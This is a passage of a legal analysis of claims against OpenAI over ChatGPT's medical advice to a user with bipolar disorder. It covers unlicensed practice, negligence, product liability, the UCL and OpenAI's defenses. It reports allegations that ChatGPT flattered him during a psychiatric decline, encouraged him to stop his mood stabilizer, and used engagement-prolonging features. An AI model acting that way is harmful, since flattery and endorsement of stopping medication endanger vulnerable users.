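California appeals courts have repeatedly said that negligence per se is not a separate cause of action, though lawyers often plead it as a separate count. In *Quiroz v. Seventh Avenue Center* (2006), a case about the death of a patient in a care facility, the court treated it as an evidentiary presumption within an ordinary negligence claim. Section 669's placement among other presumptions in the Evidence Code supports this.

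Some of the dispute is about labels. If Rosenthal's complaint has a separate count for negligence per se, a judge may strike it or treat it as part of his negligence claim. His lawyers could usually fix this by moving the same allegations into the negligence claim. Lines's lawyers avoided the problem by calling their count negligence and putting the business code in brackets. ArentFox Schiff describes the licensing claim in the Winters case as negligence per se, but also lists "the unauthorized practice of medicine" separately among his eight claims.

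The more important question is where the duty of care comes from. In *California Service Station Association v. American Home Assurance* (1998), an appeals court held that a plaintiff needs a workable negligence claim before section 669 can help. On that view, Rosenthal can use section 2052 to show that OpenAI was careless, but not to establish that OpenAI owed Rosenthal a duty of care. An older case, *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), supports using a statute for both purposes. The California Supreme Court relied on a criminal law against serving drunk customers when it held that a bar owner owed a duty to other people on the road. Legislators later overturned the result for people who serve alcohol, but plaintiffs can still cite the court's general reasoning.

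Rosenthal may not need *Vesely*. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. A company whose product talks to people about their medication has a hard time arguing that it owes them no care. It is harder to determine how much care the company owes, and the presumption would help him on that question.

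### *Brown v. Shyne* and the missing license

The classic objection to this route comes from *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 New York case. A woman became paralyzed after a series of treatments from a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine, and she sued him for negligence. The trial judge told the jurors that they could treat his violation of the licensing law as some evidence of negligence, and they found in her favor.

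New York's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Irving Lehman, who wrote for the majority, accepted that the chiropractor had committed a crime and that the law existed to protect patients from unskilled treatment. But he reasoned that a license does not give its holder any skill. The missing license had not hurt the woman if the chiropractor had treated her as carefully as a competent doctor would, so she needed evidence about the treatment itself to prove that he had been careless.

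Judge Frederick Crane dissented. He argued that the licensing requirement existed to prevent injuries like this one, so the violation was a direct cause of the paralysis. He also objected to making the patient prove how a chiropractor should have performed a treatment that the law did not allow him to give.

Lehman's reasoning is hard to fault logically, but it puts a heavy burden on patients, who have to prove what an unlicensed practitioner did wrong in a treatment they may not understand. New York's legislature eased that burden in 1971 with an amendment, now section 4504(d) of the state's civil practice rules, that makes unlicensed practice of medicine prima facie evidence of negligence when the treatment caused the injury. That is enough to take the case to a jury, though the defendant can still argue that the treatment was careful.

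California has no equivalent of the New York amendment, and its appellate courts do not appear to have decided whether *Brown* applies to Section 2052. OpenAI can point out that section 669 requires the violation to cause the injury, which is close to Lehman's own test. It can also cite the California courts' long-standing rule that driving without a license does not show that someone drove badly, unless the reason for having no license contributed to the crash.

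Section 1029.8 gives Rosenthal some support. It applies when a person causes injury "as a result of" performing services that require a license, so the wording links the injury to the services without requiring proof that a license would have made them safer. But section 1029.8 only increases damages that a plaintiff has won on another ground, so it can't settle what section 669 means.

Rosenthal's best answer is probably that *Brown* depends on a comparison that makes little sense for a chatbot. An unlicensed chiropractor could, at least in theory, have qualified for a license and given the same treatment, and the patient would have suffered the same injury. OpenAI, as a company, could never have qualified, so it could obey Section 2052 only by keeping ChatGPT from giving this advice. Rosenthal would then never have read the reply about his mood stabilizer. This argument also matches his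 reported position that ChatGPT should have declined to advise him.

That argument should at least make a judge hesitate before following the New York result. But OpenAI could still face liability for advice that a good psychiatrist might have given, which is the unfairness that worried Lehman. A judge who disliked that outcome could let the jury hear about Section 2052 as one piece of evidence, without any presumption attached.

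Part of *Brown* could also help Rosenthal. Lehman said that a person who offers treatment must meet the standards of those who provide it lawfully. If California followed that part of the decision, Rosenthal could lose the presumption and still ask the jury to compare ChatGPT's advice with a competent doctor's. He would then need a psychiatrist to explain why the advice was bad. OpenAI would deny that it offered treatment, so the two sides would again argue about what the chats contain.

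A defendant in OpenAI's position would also lack the protections that California gives licensed doctors. In 2026, the state caps what a surviving patient can win from a health care provider for pain and suffering at $470,000. Patients must also generally sue within a year of discovering the injury, while the ordinary deadline for personal injury in California is two years. Both rules cover only licensed providers. Rosenthal entered the hospital in 2025 and sued in October 2026, so the one-year deadline might have barred a similar case against a doctor.

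### The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law

The UCL forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can treat a violation of another law as unfair competition, even if that law gives private people no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a private company accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to children, which was a crime under the Penal Code. The California Supreme Court let the claim go ahead whether or not the criminal statute gave the company a right to sue. The same reasoning should let Rosenthal use Section 2052.

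This route avoids most of the argument about *Brown v. Shyne*, since he would not have to show that the advice was careless or that the lack of a license made him ill. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the illegal practice. The plaintiff in the cigarette case did not face this requirement, which voters added to the UCL in 2004 through Proposition 64 after businesses complained about lawsuits from people they had never dealt with.

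Weeks of psychiatric suffering do not count as lost money. Fees for ChatGPT might, but the press accounts don't make clear whether Rosenthal paid any. Even if he did, OpenAI could argue that he paid for reasons other than the medical advice, since he reportedly started using ChatGPT to write poetry and might have kept paying for that. If he used the free version, he would need to show another loss. Some plaintiffs in other cases have argued that their personal data was property, and judges have disagreed about whether to accept that argument.

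His hospital bills are a more promising loss to claim. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court listed several kinds of economic injury that give a person the right to sue, including having to pay for something that would otherwise have been unnecessary. A deductible for a hospital stay fits that description if the illegal advice led to the stay, so he would have to prove medical causation for this claim too.

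Even then, Rosenthal could not use the UCL to make OpenAI pay the bills. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court confirmed that private plaintiffs can't get damages under the UCL. They can get restitution, which is the return of money or property the defendant took from them, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Restitution would not cover what Rosenthal paid the hospital, because OpenAI never received that money. If he had the $20-a-month version of ChatGPT for seven months, the most he could recover would be the $140 in subscription fees.

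The injunction is therefore the main reason to use this route. *Kwikset* also held that a plaintiff can seek one even if he has no right to restitution. According to ArentFox Schiff, the orders Winters wants include built-in refusals to diagnose or treat and a pause on ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. The refusals would make ChatGPT do what Rosenthal says it should have done for him, and they would affect everyone else who uses it.

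A judge, not a jury, decides UCL claims and has a lot of freedom over the remedy, which could hurt Rosenthal. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court let a trial judge decline a UCL claim about nursing home staffing because deciding it would have made the court a regulator of a complicated industry. OpenAI could make a similar argument against an order governing how it answers millions of medical questions. Rosenthal's lawyers would be wise to request a simple order, such as one barring ChatGPT from telling users to change the dose of a prescribed psychiatric drug.

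Living in Washington should cause Rosenthal less trouble under the UCL than under section 669. In *Norwest Mortgage v. Superior Court* (1999), an appeals court allowed nonresidents to bring UCL claims over conduct inside California, but not over injuries caused by conduct elsewhere. Rosenthal would argue that the unlawful practice was running ChatGPT from San Francisco, while OpenAI would argue that any treatment took place wherever he read the replies. Winters is making a similar attempt from Florida. Hansen notes in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that Winters has a UCL claim alongside claims for negligent undertaking and invasion of privacy.

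The injunction could also rest on California's newer law on AI products that pose as clinicians. That law came too late to cover what Rosenthal read in 2025, but an injunction controls future conduct, so a judge would look at the law in force when issuing it. Rosenthal would still need evidence that ChatGPT implies it has a license.

### Negligent undertaking

Negligent undertaking is liability for carelessly performing a service one has taken on. The law generally does not require people to help strangers, but someone who starts to help must do it with reasonable care. The usual example is a passerby who begins a rescue and leaves the victim worse off. The helper can be liable even if the service was free, so OpenAI could not avoid this claim by showing that Rosenthal used the free version.

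California courts follow the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. A defendant is liable if it took on a service that it should have recognized as necessary to protect someone, performed it without reasonable care, and caused physical harm. The carelessness must also have increased the risk of harm, or the injured person must have relied on the service.

Rosenthal could describe the service in two ways. The first is the advice itself. ChatGPT did not have to discuss his mood stabilizer, but once it did, OpenAI had to make sure it did so carefully. His reliance would be his decision to stop the drug, and perhaps his decision not to call his doctor first. This is a natural reading of the facts, but if he had firmly decided to stop the drug before he asked, he did not rely on the answer.

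The second possible service is protection from dangerous conversations. Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* alleges that OpenAI told the public its model had safeguards to recognize users in a medical crisis and encourage them to get professional help. A company that promises such safeguards has arguably taken on the job of running them properly. Rosenthal would have to show either that he knew about the safeguards and relied on them, or that their failure left him in more danger than if OpenAI had never offered them. The increased danger is hard to prove, because a chatbot with poor safeguards is usually no more dangerous than the same chatbot with none.

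Courts tend to define the service narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched silicone for the implant manufacturer. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because Dow had no reason to think its research was necessary for the safety of implant patients. OpenAI could similarly argue that it provides a general writing and information tool, not a service for protecting people with bipolar symptoms. But Dow Chemical never dealt with the women, whereas ChatGPT allegedly answered Rosenthal's questions about his own treatment.

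The physical harm requirement is another difficulty. Rosenthal's reported injury is a mental health crisis followed by weeks in psychiatric care, part of it involuntary. A judge might accept a severe episode of a diagnosed illness as physical harm, especially if Rosenthal lost sleep, lost weight or hurt himself, but the press accounts don't mention physical symptoms. A judge could also read "physical" strictly, which would leave him with ordinary negligence, where the law is more flexible about psychiatric injuries.

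Unlike the claims based on Section 2052, negligent undertaking requires Rosenthal to show that the advice was careless. He would need his chat logs and probably a psychiatrist's testimony. But he could win without persuading a judge that software can practice medicine. He could also bring much the same claim under Washington law, where courts also hold people responsible for help they give carelessly.

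## Can ChatGPT be both a defective product and an unlicensed practitioner?

Strict product liability holds a maker liable for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. It's unclear from the press accounts whether Rosenthal brought such a claim, but his allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT more for engagement than for safety would be a natural basis for one.

Courts apply strict liability to products but generally not to services such as medical care. To bring a strict liability claim, Rosenthal would have to treat ChatGPT as a product with a faulty design, whereas his licensing claim requires him to treat OpenAI as something closer to a clinic that gave him bad treatment.

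Other plaintiffs have made both arguments in one complaint. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was in effect practicing psychotherapy without a license, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). TNW's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that courts have not settled whether such a chatbot is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a misused tool.

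### Two tests for a defective design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader, the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, rely on this test against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to cultivate intimacy with a minor. Rosenthal is 39, so he would need a different argument, such as that people who open a program to write poetry don't expect it to praise them during a psychiatric decline and support them in quitting their medication.

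OpenAI would probably reply that this test does not suit a language model. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver's ankles broke when a wheel collapsed into the floor of her car during a crash. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could not know from ordinary experience how safely a car should perform in that kind of collision. But the court added that drivers do expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, however complicated its engine is. Support for stopping a psychiatric drug could reasonably count as that kind of obvious failure. Constant praise less clearly qualifies, since many people like it and few would call it dangerous.

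The risk-benefit test is probably better for Rosenthal. He would have to show that the design helped cause his injury, and OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

To apply this test to a chatbot allegedly built to prolong use, Rosenthal should identify specific features. In Tech Justice Law's complaint, lawyers for Michael Lines, who also has a bipolar diagnosis, point to questions at the end of replies that invited him to keep talking, and to updates that allegedly let the model mirror a user's mood. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make a similar argument about flattery and imitated emotion. Rosenthal's lawyers would need to find the same features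 in his own chats.

Users would lose little if OpenAI removed the closing questions, so the company would have trouble defending them if they contributed to his crisis. But a product isn't defective just because it holds people's attention. People also stay up late reading good novels, and a follow-up question can be useful when a user has left out something important.

The weighing is harder for drug advice. The obvious safer design is a chatbot that refuses to discuss changes to a prescribed psychiatric drug. OpenAI could answer that such refusals would hurt people who can't reach a doctor, including some who need to hear that stopping suddenly is dangerous. A chatbot with a narrower restriction could explain that danger but refuse to endorse stopping the drug or help plan it.

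Advocate Magazine offers Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth researchers, as a safer alternative. In a clinical trial, people with depression who used it had 51% fewer symptoms on average. Therabot shows that a safer mental health chatbot is possible, but its designers built it for therapy and still wanted clinicians to supervise it. OpenAI can fairly say that Therabot isn't a substitute for a general writing tool.

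OpenAI might also ask for the exemption that California gives prescription drugs. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that drug manufacturers are not strictly liable for design defects, partly because it feared such liability would keep useful drugs off the market. The comparison seems weak because a prescription drug goes through federal review and reaches the patient through a doctor, while ChatGPT reached Rosenthal directly.

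### Failure to warn

A product with a sound design can still be defective if the manufacturer does not warn about its dangers. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the Supreme Court of California allowed such a claim against the manufacturer of a sleeping pill. A manufacturer is liable only if it knew of the danger or could have learned of it from the scientific knowledge available at the time. The danger must also be substantial and one that ordinary consumers would not recognize, and the lack of a warning must have contributed to the injury.

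Rosenthal has good evidence on what OpenAI knew before he reportedly began using ChatGPT in June 2025. By March of that year, a joint study by OpenAI and MIT had linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and in May the company acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI can respond that withdrawing the update solved the problem, and that a link between heavy use and loneliness does not show which caused the other.

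ChatGPT displayed a notice that it could make mistakes. This warned users about factual errors, but not about a tendency to agree with the user or the risk of becoming dependent on ChatGPT. A user could check every drug interaction and still not realize that ChatGPT might have supported the opposite decision just as warmly.

This claim is weakest on whether a warning would have changed anything. Shamblin's parents argue that a warning would have made their son more skeptical and led him to seek help from people. But Rosenthal had a doctor and still decided to stop taking the drug that doctor had prescribed, so OpenAI will doubt that a written warning would have changed his mind.

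### Products, services and ideas

All three tests assume that ChatGPT is a product. The usual starting point for California's exclusion of services is *Gagne v. Bertran* (1954). In that case, a man tested the soil on some building lots and told the buyers that the loose fill was much shallower than it was. The California Supreme Court held that people who sell advice to guide others in their affairs are "not liable in the absence of negligence or intentional misconduct." Customers can expect an adviser to take reasonable care, but not to guarantee that the advice is right.

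Courts have applied the same idea to health care. The California Court of Appeal held in *Hector v. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (1986) that a patient with a defective pacemaker could not hold the hospital strictly liable, because patients pay a hospital mainly for professional services. The decision did not protect the pacemaker's manufacturer from strict liability.

Pharmacies are a closer case because they sell goods. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985), the Supreme Court of California refused to hold a pharmacy strictly liable for the cancer a woman developed after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. It relied partly on a statute that described pharmacy as a health service profession, and it worried that pharmacies would otherwise stop stocking some useful drugs.

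OpenAI would have difficulty using *Murphy* because California has never recognized chatbot companies as a health profession. The company would also have to argue that ChatGPT provides a service much like a pharmacist's, which would support Rosenthal's licensing claim.

OpenAI's safest position is that ChatGPT's answers are information, like the contents of a book, rather than a product or a professional service. The main authority is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. Partly out of concern for free speech, the court held that strict liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's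 accuracy.

*Winter* is a serious obstacle for any claim that ChatGPT's answers were themselves the defect. A wrong answer about a drug interaction, like a wrong description of a mushroom, is bad information that someone relied on. But Putnam did not write the guide, and every buyer got the same text, while OpenAI's own system wrote each reply to Rosenthal. The judges also distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what it was designed to do.

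In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a California appeals court had already applied strict liability to a chart that left out the highest hill near an airport, after a plane using it crashed. A reply that turns a user's weight and symptoms into a dose in milligrams has something in common with such a chart, but encouraging words about quitting a drug have very little in common with it.

A court can also treat a chatbot as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about ideas or expression, as in a ruling described in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). That appears to be the federal ruling on Character.AI in Florida, which does not bind a California judge. Advocate Magazine overstates the law in suggesting that a California court has also recognized chatbots as products, because the decision it cites concerned Facebook, Instagram and other social media.

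The social media cases give Rosenthal mixed support. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats the verdict as a reason to extend product liability to those features. But the state judge overseeing those cases had dismissed the strict liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claims go forward. The verdict therefore shows that a jury will hold companies liable for a harmful digital design, but it doesn't establish that the design is a product.

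### Professional judgment as a standard of care

If OpenAI provided a service, Rosenthal would have to show that the company fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law requires of a defendant. A California doctor must use the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful doctors would use in similar circumstances. Jurors would compare a psychiatrist with other psychiatrists, and they usually need expert testimony to do so.

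A competent prescriber whose patient wants to stop a mood stabilizer would first find out why. If the problem is side effects, a lower dose or another drug may solve it. The prescriber would also review the patient's past episodes, other medications and any suicide attempts. Stimulants for attention deficit can worsen mania, so checking the other medications would matter for someone with Rosenthal's reported history. For a patient on lithium, the prescriber would also look at recent blood, kidney and thyroid tests.

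If the patient still wanted to stop, the prescriber would normally lower the dose gradually and watch for a relapse. British national guidelines recommend taking at least four weeks to come off lithium, and preferably up to three months. An expert can't be this specific about Rosenthal's case until the name of his drug is public.

An adult patient can refuse treatment, but the refusal does not end the doctor's responsibility. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman who had declined a Pap smear later died of cervical cancer. The California Supreme Court held that her doctor had a duty to explain the risks of declining. The ruling helps Rosenthal answer the objection that he made the decision himself. Held to a doctor's standard, ChatGPT should at least have told him clearly what could happen if he stopped.

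Malpractice normally requires a doctor-patient relationship. In *Rainer v. Grossman* (1973), a professor at a medical conference gave an opinion about another doctor's patient, and an appeals court held that he owed the patient no duty. But a relationship can begin when a doctor starts advising someone about their own care, even without payment or a physical examination. If ChatGPT discussed Rosenthal's drugs with him over several months, that looks more like a consultation than a lecture. Without such a relationship, he could still sue for ordinary negligence, but he could not hold ChatGPT to a psychiatrist's standard of care.

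OpenAI will object that it is not a doctor and that comparing it with one is unfair. The Restatement of Torts requires people who provide professional services to exercise the skill of that profession, unless they have represented that they have less skill. OpenAI could cite its warnings that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. But that exception makes most sense for services that anyone may lawfully offer, and it would be odd if an unlicensed healer could lower the standard just by admitting they had no training.

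*Fein v. Permanente Medical Group* (1985) gives Rosenthal some help. A nurse practitioner saw a man with chest pains who turned out to be having a heart attack, and the trial judge told the jury to hold her to a doctor's standard. The California Supreme Court ruled that this was a mistake because the legislature had authorized nurses to do some of the work doctors do. Chatbots have no such authorization, so OpenAI cannot claim a lower professional standard. Judge Lehman reached a similar result for unlicensed healers in *Brown v. Shyne*, though California courts have apparently never extended either idea to software.

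### The malpractice damages cap

*Fein* also upheld California's cap on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain, suffering and similar losses. The jury had awarded the patient $500,000 for these losses, and the law at the time reduced that to $250,000. For surviving patients, the cap is $470,000 in 2026 and will rise by $40,000 each January until it reaches $750,000. The cap in force at the time of judgment applies, so non-economic damages in a 2028 judgment would be limited to $550,000.

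Suppose a jury awarded Rosenthal $300,000 for hospital bills and lost income and $2 million for suffering. These figures are invented.

| Defendant, with judgment in 2026 | Bills and lost income | Suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed psychiatrist | $300,000 | $470,000 | $770,000 |
| OpenAI | $300,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,300,000 |

The cap applies to licensed providers only for services within the scope of their license, and OpenAI has no license. A judge could therefore hold OpenAI to a psychiatrist's standard of care and still deny it the cap.

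OpenAI could call this one-sided and argue that doctors accept malpractice law's demanding standard in return for limited liability. That argument has some force against holding OpenAI to a doctor's standard at all, but it is a much weaker reason to apply the cap, because doctors also accept training, exams and discipline by a state board. The cap also applies only to professional negligence, so it would not limit OpenAI's strict liability.

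### Pleading both theories

California lets plaintiffs plead inconsistent legal theories in the alternative, so the licensing claim should not by itself defeat a product claim on demurrer. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge tentatively ruled that plaintiffs could proceed with a strict liability claim just by alleging that the Uber app was a product, and could try to prove it later. The ruling is not a precedent, and another judge might decide at the start whether an app is a product.

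This mostly postpones the problem until trial, when the judge would have to decide whether to let jurors consider strict liability at all. The chat logs could help one theory while hurting the other. If ChatGPT closely tailored its advice to Rosenthal's condition, the licensing claim is stronger, but the advice also looks more like the personal services in *Gagne*. If it gave everyone the same answer, the licensing claim is weaker, and OpenAI can compare the answer to a page in the mushroom guide.

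Rosenthal's lawyers could avoid much of the conflict by applying each theory to different conduct. The product claim would cover features that affected all users, such as excessive praise and questions that kept people talking, while the licensing claim would cover the replies about his own drugs. In *Hector*, one company made the pacemaker and another provided the care, but the decision doesn't prevent a single company from doing both.

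The division between ChatGPT's design and its words is less clear for its alleged failure to refuse Rosenthal's drug questions. Refusing is a design choice that OpenAI makes for all users, but the lack of a refusal could hurt Rosenthal only through the advice he received. A judge could therefore treat the allegation as a design defect claim or as a complaint about ChatGPT's words. Ordinary negligence is the safer claim here, because a company must use reasonable care whether it supplies a product or a service.

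## What can OpenAI say in its defense?

The press accounts mention no court filing by OpenAI in Rosenthal's case, so the best guide to its defenses is what it has argued in earlier ChatGPT injury cases. One is the suit by Adam Raine's parents. In another, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband.

| Defense | Has OpenAI raised it in a ChatGPT injury case? |
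|---|---|
| The user broke the terms of use | Yes, against the Raine family |
| The terms limit what a user can win | Yes, against the Raine family |
| OpenAI could not foresee the harm and had no duty to warn | Yes, in the Florida State case |
| The First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output | Yes, in the Florida State case |
| Section 230 bars the claims | Reportedly, against the Raine family |
| ChatGPT is a service, not a product | Yes, in JCCP 5431 |
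| The user agreed to arbitration | Apparently not |
| California can't require a license for advice that consists only of words | Apparently not |
| The AI acted on its own | Apparently not |

OpenAI's foreseeability argument would be weaker against Rosenthal than in the case over the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. There, another person's crime came between the chatbot and the victim. Rosenthal used ChatGPT himself, and it is easy to foresee that bad advice about a user's medication might hurt him.

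OpenAI's filings in the coordinated proceeding describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That description helps OpenAI against strict product liability but makes the licensing claim more plausible.

### Disclaimers and terms of use

When Rosenthal reportedly began using ChatGPT in June 2025, OpenAI's terms of use dated December 11, 2024 were in force. In them, OpenAI told users not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice." A notice by the chat box read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

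OpenAI has been more direct with reporters. After Sam's family sued, it told Bloomberg Law that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical or mental health care." In response to Winters, it said it tells people in its terms not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. The passage on professional advice in its 2024 terms is less specific. OpenAI would need to show where the stronger wording appeared in 2025 and that Rosenthal had agreed to it.

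Disclaimers are most useful against an accusation that OpenAI held itself out as a medical professional, since a company that tells users to see a professional is not obviously posing as one. They help much less against the ban on treating and prescribing without a license, which applies even if the patient isn't deceived.

OpenAI's warnings to users helped it win a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and the host sued. A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings would not have taken the output as fact. But the journalist had doubted the story and checked it, while Rosenthal says he relied on ChatGPT's advice.

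Rosenthal's best reply is that ChatGPT's answers contradicted the warning, an argument Winters makes in detail. EMARKETER reports that ChatGPT allegedly told Winters at first to see a physician, then dropped that advice in later conversations and suggested specific drug regimens. In his complaint, which Tech Justice Law published, Winters counts several hundred messages with personalized medical advice. The press accounts give no such count for Rosenthal.

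Independent testing also found that warnings had become rare. In 2025, Sonali Sharma and colleagues at Stanford tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, on medical questions. Fewer than 1% of the answers from that year's models contained a medical disclaimer, compared with about 26% in 2022. If Rosenthal's chats follow the same pattern, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on the terms and the small notice, which few people read closely.

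### Misuse and the October 2025 policy

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI attributed Adam's death at least partly to his own misuse of ChatGPT, which it also called unauthorized and unforeseeable, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Similar referrals in Rosenthal's chats would help the company more than its terms of use would, because he would have seen them while asking about his medication.

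The misuse argument is weak against Rosenthal. OpenAI had clear rules to cite against Adam, since its terms required minors to have a parent's permission and its policies prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. Rosenthal is an adult who asked about his own treatment. The closest rule in the 2024 terms barred people from using output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about that person. OpenAI could argue that Rosenthal broke this rule by making medical decisions about himself, but the rule's other examples include credit, housing and employment, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it for people making decisions about someone else.

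In California, misuse of a product generally excuses the manufacturer only if the misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI would struggle to show that here, because about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask a health question each week, according to company data cited by EMARKETER.

A later usage policy comes closer to what Rosenthal describes. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI prohibited using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice," without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. OpenAI already had a similar rule for developers who built apps on its models, though Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, a law firm's summary, presents the restriction as new. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said at the time that the models' behavior had not changed.

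Rosenthal could not have broken that policy before it took effect on October 29, and the press accounts don't say whether he entered the hospital before or after that date. The policy may still cover some of the advice he says he received after he left the hospital. But its wording could help him, because OpenAI acknowledged that tailored medical advice can require a license while its own product was allegedly giving such advice.

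OpenAI could try to keep the policy out of evidence. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code stops plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence. The section would apply only if the policy came after the injury and counts as a safety measure, and the second condition is doubtful if ChatGPT kept answering as before. The California Supreme Court also held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the section does not apply to strict liability claims.

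### The damages limit and arbitration

OpenAI also cited the limit on liability in its terms of use against the Raine family, Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The 2024 terms capped what a user could recover at the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Even if Rosenthal had a paid account, this would leave him with very little.

California courts would probably not enforce the cap against the licensing claim. Section 1668 of the Civil Code voids contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for breaking the law, even through carelessness. In *Capri v. L.A. Fitness* (2006), an appeals court applied it to a release signed by a gym member who later slipped by a pool, because he alleged that the gym had violated health and safety laws. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's release in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), partly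 because patients need medical care and can't bargain over the terms. *Tunkl* helps Rosenthal more if ChatGPT's advice closely resembles a doctor's.

The arbitration clause may be a greater threat to the lawsuit. The 2024 terms sent most disputes to a private arbitrator unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening an account. If a judge enforced the clause, Rosenthal would lose his right to a jury, and there might never be a public ruling on whether ChatGPT practiced medicine. He could still seek an injunction that protects the public, because *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) prevents companies from using such clauses to take away that right. OpenAI doesn't appear to have demanded arbitration in the other injury cases, perhaps because it would rather have one judge manage them together.

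Another clause in the terms made California law govern the agreement, which could help Rosenthal if OpenAI argued that Washington law should apply. OpenAI would answer that the clause covers disputes over the contract, not injuries from medical advice. Even so, OpenAI would be in an awkward position objecting to the law it chose for its users.

### OpenAI's health marketing

Rosenthal can compare the disclaimers with how OpenAI promoted its products. In May 2025, a month before he reportedly began using ChatGPT, the company released HealthBench, which it had built with 262 physicians to test how well AI models handle health conversations. HealthBench was a research project that few consumers would have seen, so it is weak evidence of holding out, but it is better evidence that OpenAI knew people were bringing medical problems to its models.

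The launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 was much closer to advertising. OpenAI called it "our best model yet for health-related questions," and its chief executive, Sam Altman, invited a cancer patient on stage to describe how ChatGPT had helped her understand her diagnosis and weigh treatment. The announcement also said that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. Rosenthal may have been using ChatGPT at the time, but if he was already in the hospital, the launch cannot have influenced what he did before he was admitted.

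ChatGPT Health, a separate space in the app where users can connect their medical records, launched in January 2026, after Rosenthal's hospitalization, so it can't be evidence of what he believed in 2025. OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care, not replace it. The launch would matter more to a request for an injunction, such as the one from Sam's family, who have asked for an order that would make OpenAI pause its healthcare products, according to Bloomberg Law.

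In its *TJLP Statement on the Introduction of ChatGPT Health* (2026), Tech Justice Law Project warned that the new product could also help OpenAI hide evidence, because the company might claim the confidentiality that protects conversations between patients and doctors. This seems unlikely to work against Rosenthal. In California, the patient holds that protection and can waive it, and OpenAI would undermine its own position that it is not practicing medicine if it claimed it.

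### Free speech and professional advice

The First Amendment restricts government, but it also applies when a state court awards damages for something a defendant said. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in the Florida State case has asked the court to reject the free speech defense. In Rosenthal's case, OpenAI could make the more specific argument that California can't require a license for advice that consists only of words.

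Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must prove that such a law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. For years, however, some lower courts gave states more freedom to regulate what professionals told their clients.

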